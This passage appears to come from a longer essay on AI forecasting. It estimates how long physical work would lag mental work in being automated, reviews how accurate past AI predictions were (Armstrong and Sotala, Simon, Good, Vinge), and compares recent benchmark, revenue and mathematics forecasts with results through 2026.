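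The evidence allows a very wide range of delays. The delay could be perhaps two years if superhuman AI invents much faster ways to make machines, which can't be ruled out but relies on technology that doesn't exist. With today's production methods and robots that work as soon as AGI arrives, the delay is about seven years. It is fifteen years or longer if engineers first need something like Shao's decade to get dexterity and reliability right, and factories then need at least five more years. If some essential work needs people indefinitely, the delay has no end date.

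| Delay | Physical work automated if mental work is automated in 2030 | If in 2035 | If in 2041 | Latest date for mental work if physical work is to follow by late 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2032 | 2037 | 2043 | Late 2039 |
| 7 years | 2037 | 2042 | 2048 | Late 2034 |
| 15 years | 2045 | 2050 | 2056 | Late 2026 |
| 30 years | 2060 | 2065 | 2071 | Already past |

A delay of seven to fifteen years seems the most reasonable guess for work across the whole world. Machines could take over factory and warehouse work much sooner, and home care and repairs to old buildings much later. The delay will probably be shorter the later AI automates mental work, because robot makers are already working on hands and touch sensors. They will have had two more years to improve them if that happens in 2028, and fourteen if it happens in 2040, when much of the physical work may already be automated.

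The delay in automating physical work doesn't matter if the singularity means superintelligence, but it does if the 
term means an economy that runs without people. For such an economy to exist within fifteen years, mental work would have to be automated by about 2034, even with the seven-year delay. That is possible under Kokotajlo's forecasts. The expert panel gives AGI a less than 20% chance by then, and the AGI it forecasts still couldn't reliably do physical tasks such as unloading a dishwasher.

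## How well past forecasts of AI have done

People have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s. If they have usually predicted it would arrive in fifteen or twenty years, a writer who predicts the same today may be doing so out of habit, in which case the forecast could come true only by luck.

### Is AI always about twenty years away?

The best-known test of past AI forecasts is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It uses 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected from the literature for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the 50% date if the predictor gave probabilities. A few predictions concerned machines somewhat below or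 above the human level, and he did not adjust their dates for the difference.

More than a third of the predictions, 34 of the 95, put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The share was 34% among the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled as expert, and 39% among the other 33. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and these also clustered roughly 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that they couldn't distinguish the experts' predictions from the non-experts' or from the failed ones. This didn't surprise them, because forecasters improve when they quickly find out whether they were right, and a prediction of AI in twenty years can't give them that quick feedback.

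The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misreading of the data set. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the data set recorded how each person had reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. The paper had counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert, so an AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Sotala accepted the correction in a 2016 post of the same title and noted that Grace had caught the error because the data were public.

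Armstrong then recounted the predictions by what the predictors did for a living:

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers chose 10 to 25 years twice as often as other AI researchers. This may be because they know more about the subject, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The numbers are too small to conclude much more.

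AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, with 65 predictions left after removing duplicates, survey results and predictions that weren't really about general AI. Predictions from before and after 2000 still put AI a similar number of years away, but most of the 65 were made within twenty years of one another, so one wouldn't expect much change even if forecasters weren't repeating the same figure out of habit. People who volunteered a prediction in public gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys.

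The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for Open Philanthropy, found that about 70% of the predictions came from three sets of people: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Anyone who told Kruel in 2012 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting it for 2028 to 2037 and could still be right.

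A better way to detect a habit is to follow the same forecaster or survey over time. If the predicted wait stays the same as the years pass, the forecasters aren't responding to evidence. In surveys of AI researchers, the average wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, which doesn't fit this pattern. Kokotajlo's median for AGI has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since 2021, so his wait has shrunk almost as fast as time has passed.

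### Do people predict what they hope to live to see?

Some people also suspect that forecasters choose dates to suit their own lifespans. Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. In its strong form, the law is that people predict a great change will come just before they expect to die. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. The dates matched the years the predictors would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

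If the law held for AI, forty-year-olds would predict a wait about thirty years longer than seventy-year-olds would. In the cleaned data set, the correlation between age and predicted wait is −0.017, practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala also compared 55 predictions with the predictors' life expectancies, and only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

A weaker version does seem to be true. *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier LessWrong post about the same data, estimated that most predictors expected AI within their lifetimes. But anyone under sixty who predicts AI in twenty years can expect to live to see it, so the estimate is poor evidence of wishful thinking. AI Impacts suggests that the strong version might still hold for mind uploading, which would save the predictor's life more directly than human-level AI would.

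### Simon, Good and Vinge

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many writers date the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. With either date, the forecast is already off by more than forty years.

Simon's forecast seems less foolish in context. He was describing what machines could technically do, and he expected people to keep the work in which they had the greatest comparative advantage. His examples were manual work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment, and face-to-face services. He was badly wrong about the date but guessed well which jobs would be hardest to automate.

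Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" before the end of the century. It didn't arrive, but forecasts made with 51% confidence should fail nearly half the time, so one failure proves little. His other forecasts, which Muehlhauser also collected, count more heavily against him. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected the intelligence explosion in 1978, and in 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994. He wasn't describing quite the same event each time, but the waits were 20, 16 and 24 years. All three fall within the 16-to-25-year cluster even though the predicted date slipped by about fifteen years, as we would expect if he were forecasting out of habit.

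Vinge's prediction is only partly settled, because *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gives two deadlines. The first, thirty years after the paper, passed in 2023. The second, the end of his 2005 to 2030 range, has not yet passed. Vinge added the range because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Vinge stood by the range in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

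The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an amateur website, lists Vinge as wrong since 2023 but omits his 2030 limit. Strictly, his thirty-year prediction failed, but his range of dates has four years left. If superintelligence arrived in 2029, it would still fall within that range.

The same website also attributes to Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, a prediction he may never have made. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser found many mistakes in the article, such as giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

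Famous quotations also make the early field look more optimistic than it was. In a 1972 survey, 67 computer scientists estimated when machines would reach the intelligence of an adult human. Only 27% said within twenty years, while 42% said more than fifty, which meant after 2022. In 1977 John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, guessed "five to 500 years", a forecast that can't be proved too short before 2477.

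These cases are hard to turn into a general error rate. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at organised attempts to forecast at least ten years ahead and found little of value to learn from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Since 2022, many of the errors have instead been underestimates of AI progress. Most experts were surprised by how quickly language models improved in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, and some more recent forecasts have also been too slow.

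In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, using METR's measure. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

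Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through the newsletter and social media posts of a group called AI Digest:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
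| OSWorld: simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so they were hardly sceptical, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

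FrontierMath then added a harder top tier in July 2025, and the best AI scored about 5% on it at launch. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% by September 2026 and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. A fast rise is a forecasting error only if somebody predicted a slower one, but there are several recorded misjudgements of AI in research mathematics.

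### The mathematics of 2026

In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt put AI at about the level of a contest problem. That judgement was out of date by May, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026). Much of what followed was new to everyone:

- On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the problem both simple to explain and mathematically deep.
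- In July Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had defeated mathematicians since 1939, as Roytburg (2026) describes in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.
- In August OpenAI's Astra solved ten major open problems, using about $2,000 worth of computing to find the solutions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* records the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown saying that it had solved no Millennium Prize Problems "yet".
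- Five weeks later a stronger OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems before that, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026) notes.
- On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to 372 problems. They included 90 of the 500 top open problems in mathematics, by a ranking that Mowshowitz (2026) cites in *New Math from OpenAI*.

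A year earlier, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given only a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. One result can't show that a 60% forecast was wrong, but this one came roughly fourteen years before the deadline.

The list leaves out the failures. OpenAI had given its agents about 4,000 problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so they solved about 9%. The mathematician Terence Tao had warned about companies announcing successes without saying how many problems they tried. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore chose 68 open problems in advance and gave five AI models $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Solving two open problems chosen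 in advance is still remarkable, but it is far from being able to solve any problem one chooses.

Armstrong and Sotala had used mathematics to explain why it is hard to predict when AI will arrive. They thought people could predict "grind", meaning progress that needs only work and money, but not insight. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. AI proved a weaker version in October 2026, which the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal. Armstrong and Sotala were right that such advances are hard to predict, but it would have been a mistake to infer that this one was a long way off.

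### How AI 2027 is doing

*AI 2027* made enough concrete predictions for its authors to grade them as time passes. In August 2026 they estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

That is slower than the scenario but not slower than its authors expected. In the scenario, AI passes the human level in mid-2027, about 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028. If that means mid-2028, 39 months after publication, it implies about 70% of the scenario's pace. Lifland's median of 2031 implies 36%. On this rough comparison, progress has been at least as fast as Kokotajlo's median implied and about twice as fast as Lifland's.

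The scenario's clearest misses concern people and governments. It predicted that the public would care much more about AI by now than the chosen survey shows, and that China would have merged its leading AI projects by mid-2026. Its authors also chose the measures and dropped some older predictions from the latest grading. More importantly, the grade covers only the first sixteen months. Steady progress at 75% of the expected pace doesn't test the scenario's most disputed claim, that progress will then accelerate enormously.

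### Why benchmark forecasts may not date automation

Benchmarks are unusually easy to forecast because the tasks stay the same, past scores are public, and forecasts can be checked within months. There is no comparable record of how much of the economy's work AI can do. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems give quick feedback and rarely involve several things happening at once, whereas a real AI company has to manage millions of lines of code.

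In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Forecasters like Lifland and Erdil can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for jobs, so accurate score predictions don't show which of them has the better date for full automation.

Revenue is a more useful check, because customers pay for what AI does for them. It grew faster than even these forecasters expected, which counts against the view that AI is improving only on tests. But $30 billion in revenue is still tiny compared with the roughly $50 trillion that workers earn each year.

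The old and new errors also differ greatly in size once they are converted into time:

| Forecast | Error in time |
|---|---|
| Simon: machines capable of any work by 1980 | At least 46 years too early |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine probably by 2000 | At least 26 years too early |
| AI Digest survey: $16 billion in revenue by the end of 2025 | About 5 months too late, if growth was steady |
| Expert panel: 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026 | Probably at least several months too late |
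| *AI 2027*: first 16 months | 2 to 5 months too early |

These errors should not be treated as cancelling out. Simon and Good predicted machines that could do everything, and nobody could measure how far away those were. The recent forecasts concern abilities that people can already measure, and they cover only a year or two, which is too short a period for even a large error to amount to decades.

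A forecaster would do better to make two estimates, one for the date of a measurable milestone and one for the delay between that milestone and the event people care about, than to move every date in the same direction. Adding twenty years to every forecast because Simon was wrong would have made the forecasts of 2022 to 2026 worse. A forecaster who instead brought every date forward because of AI's results in mathematics would be assuming that other work is like proving theorems.

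Suppose someone expects AI to pass every good test of office work by the end of 2029, and to be able to do all office work eight years later, at the end of 2037. If AI passes the tests in half the expected time, the final date comes eighteen months earlier. If the delay between passing the tests and doing all the work is twice as long, the final date comes eight years later, at the end of 2045. Recent experience is a good reason to shorten the estimated time to pass the tests, but it provides little evidence about the delay, so most of the uncertainty should be about the delay.
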